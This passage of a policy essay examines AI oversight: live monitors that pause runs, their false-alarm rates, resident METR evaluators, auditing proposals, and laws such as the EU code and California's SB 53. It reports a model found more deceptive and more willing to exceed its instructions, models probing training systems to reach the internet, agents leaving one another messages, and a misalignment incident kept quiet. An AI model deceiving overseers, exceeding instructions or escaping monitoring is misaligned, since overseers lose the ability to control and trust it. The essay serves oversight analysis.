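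The most useful recommendation for warnings outside the listed tests may be OpenAI's proposed alarm, which would urgently call a person and automatically pause the run. The alarm would be part of live monitoring meant to catch nearly all misbehaviour. If such an alarm had stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, somebody would have had to justify restarting it.

A monitor that catches nearly every dangerous run will often raise false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains something dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 percent of those runs but also stops 2 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs it would stop 95 dangerous runs and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 20 would be real. Staff who had restarted twenty harmless runs in a row might mark the next one "reviewed and resumed" without reading the transcript, which would turn the review into another checkbox even though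 the monitor still worked as designed.

Attempted escapes are harder to fake than paperwork because the result depends on whether an attempt succeeds, as it does with the undercover investigators at American airports. OpenAI wrote in November that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside its training systems or to contact agents they should have no contact with. The September guidelines cover only training, not the use of models by employees or the public. Zvi Mowshowitz thought they would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice if it implemented "the real versions of all of this".

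OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for listed tests than for safety cases. OpenAI's own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond its instructions. The decision doesn't show that a written argument would catch a fault for which no test exists.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish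 assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

These terms go well beyond those of METR's October review, which it had agreed to before the new arrangement. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. METR's staff could check whether a team really spent two weeks on elicitation, see which variants of a test the company ran and didn't report, and ask what happened to a worry that never reached a Risk Report. These checks cover most of the ways a list could displace judgment. The exception is loss of concern among Anthropic's own staff, which a resident outsider might even worsen if employees come to think that watching for danger is METR's job.

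The team's small size is an obvious weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners, and predicted that METR's staff would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell's company does security testing, so he has some commercial interest in audits, but a rough calculation supports his point. If the lab's staff log 1,000 unusual events a month, five of them caused by the same hidden problem, and METR reads 60 at random, it has a 27 percent chance of seeing at least one of the five. It has only about a 3 percent chance of seeing at least two, which it would need to notice a pattern.

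Random reading is a poor way to use such access, however. Six people who eat lunch with the evaluators can ask them what seems wrong, and an employee with a vague suspicion but no evidence may find it easier to mention it to a METR researcher than to write it on a form.

In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine individual models and the developer's whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

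The plan warns that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise", and several of its features are meant to prevent this. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of approving the company's, and could change the scope of an audit when something unexpected came up. They would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. An official body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The table compares the proposal with METR's two arrangements.

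| Outsiders | What they can see | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | The internal Risk Report only | METR, within one section of the report | Anthropic had a veto |
| METR's resident team | Internal tools and systems | METR | METR, with limited redactions |
| Auditors in the January proposal | Model internals, training and governance records, staff interviews | The auditors, who can widen the scope | Auditors and company publish a summary or redacted version, and the board gets the full report |

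Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, so they would gain work and influence from it. The proposal uses other industries as precedents, but Michael Power's account of British auditing shows how badly auditing can go. Auditors' freedom to follow up on something unexpected protects judgment, but it is expensive and hard to standardise, so a company choosing between two accredited auditors would have a reason to prefer the one who sticks to the agreed list. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to prevent companies from shopping around, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

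### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compares several American bills with European rules up to June 2026. According to the paper, they have four duties in common: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. These laws can force a careless developer to write a list, but most do little to make the developer look beyond it.

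The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, goes furthest. Companies that sign it must test for four named risks, run a structured search for other serious risks their models might pose, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations. They are also expected to have a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about risk, surveying them anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns, and acting on what they report. CSIS considers the culture measures basic. A company could also satisfy many of them on paper by running a yearly survey and filing the answers.

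Even detailed rules don't cover every event. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes an episode that OpenAI's leaders reportedly kept quiet about for weeks while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had treated the episode as a research finding because, unlike the Hugging Face incident, it had no security consequences for another company. Although OpenAI had signed the code, it said that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The code's deadlines don't cleanly cover an event like this one, but OpenAI's own reporting process might.

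California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees who work on risk if they warn of a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when no rule has been broken. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous channel and update them monthly on their concerns. This helps employees raise concerns that the listed tests don't cover. But the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who had seen only agents leaving one another messages would have had trouble making that case. New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower protections before it became law.

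Lawmakers also disagree about outside checks. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation or auditing, but the final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outsiders. The EU code requires outside evaluators but allows exceptions, for instance when a company can't find suitable experts. Illinois kept the requirement, and its audits begin in 2028. If the Illinois auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, the developer with the vaguest framework will find it easiest to pass.

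### Whether enforcement makes developers promise less

When the law requires a developer to keep its safety promises, open-ended promises carry more legal risk than specific ones. A developer that promises to "run these five biology tests before release" can prove it did so by producing a log. A promise to "investigate any unexplained behaviour before release" is easy to break and hard to defend, because after an accident a prosecutor will almost always find an odd transcript that nobody followed up.

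Suppose a company makes an open-ended promise to properly investigate every odd event it notices. If it notices 1,000 in a year and properly investigates 95 percent of them, it has broken the promise 50 times and could in theory owe $50 million at California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A rival that made no such promise would owe nothing, even if it investigated nothing. The company's lawyers would advise it to drop the promise, leaving only those that a checklist can prove it kept. Enforcement would then push frameworks towards the kind of compliance that critics of checklists complain about.

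Fines alone probably aren't large enough to have this effect. The California law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. A company would worry more about bad publicity and about an admitted violation being used in other lawsuits.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both keep separate documents for legal compliance, which is the best evidence that enforcement narrows promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that its legal document applies the "relevant parts" of its approach, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Nathan Calvin of Encode, in criticism relayed by thezvi, says that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker second framework, and that this framework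 has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk from internal use but lets them decide how much to promise.

One would expect this if lawyers were keeping the riskier promises out of enforceable text. The reason could also be administrative, since the laws require particular contents and a company might not want to rewrite its main policy each time a legislature passes a new law. In February 2026, after California's law had passed, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause, but Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, so the law is unlikely to be the main reason.

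OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks in its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, still includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks named in the EU code, and a section on identifying further risks. The law therefore added enforceable coverage of a danger that OpenAI's voluntary policy no longer tracks, which is the opposite of what the argument about lawyers predicts.

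Both effects may be real. Laws can put a named danger back on the list, because a developer can show that it tested for it, while discouraging promises to look for dangers nobody has named. Researchers could test this by comparing each company's legal and voluntary documents every year, separating promises that a log can show were kept from those that depend on judgment. If the judgment-based promises disappear from only the legal documents, companies are still willing to make them but not to be sued over them. If they disappear from both, the laws may have left the public worse off, although companies could also have dropped those promises for commercial reasons. Developers below the revenue limit, whose promises carry less legal risk, would be a natural comparison group.
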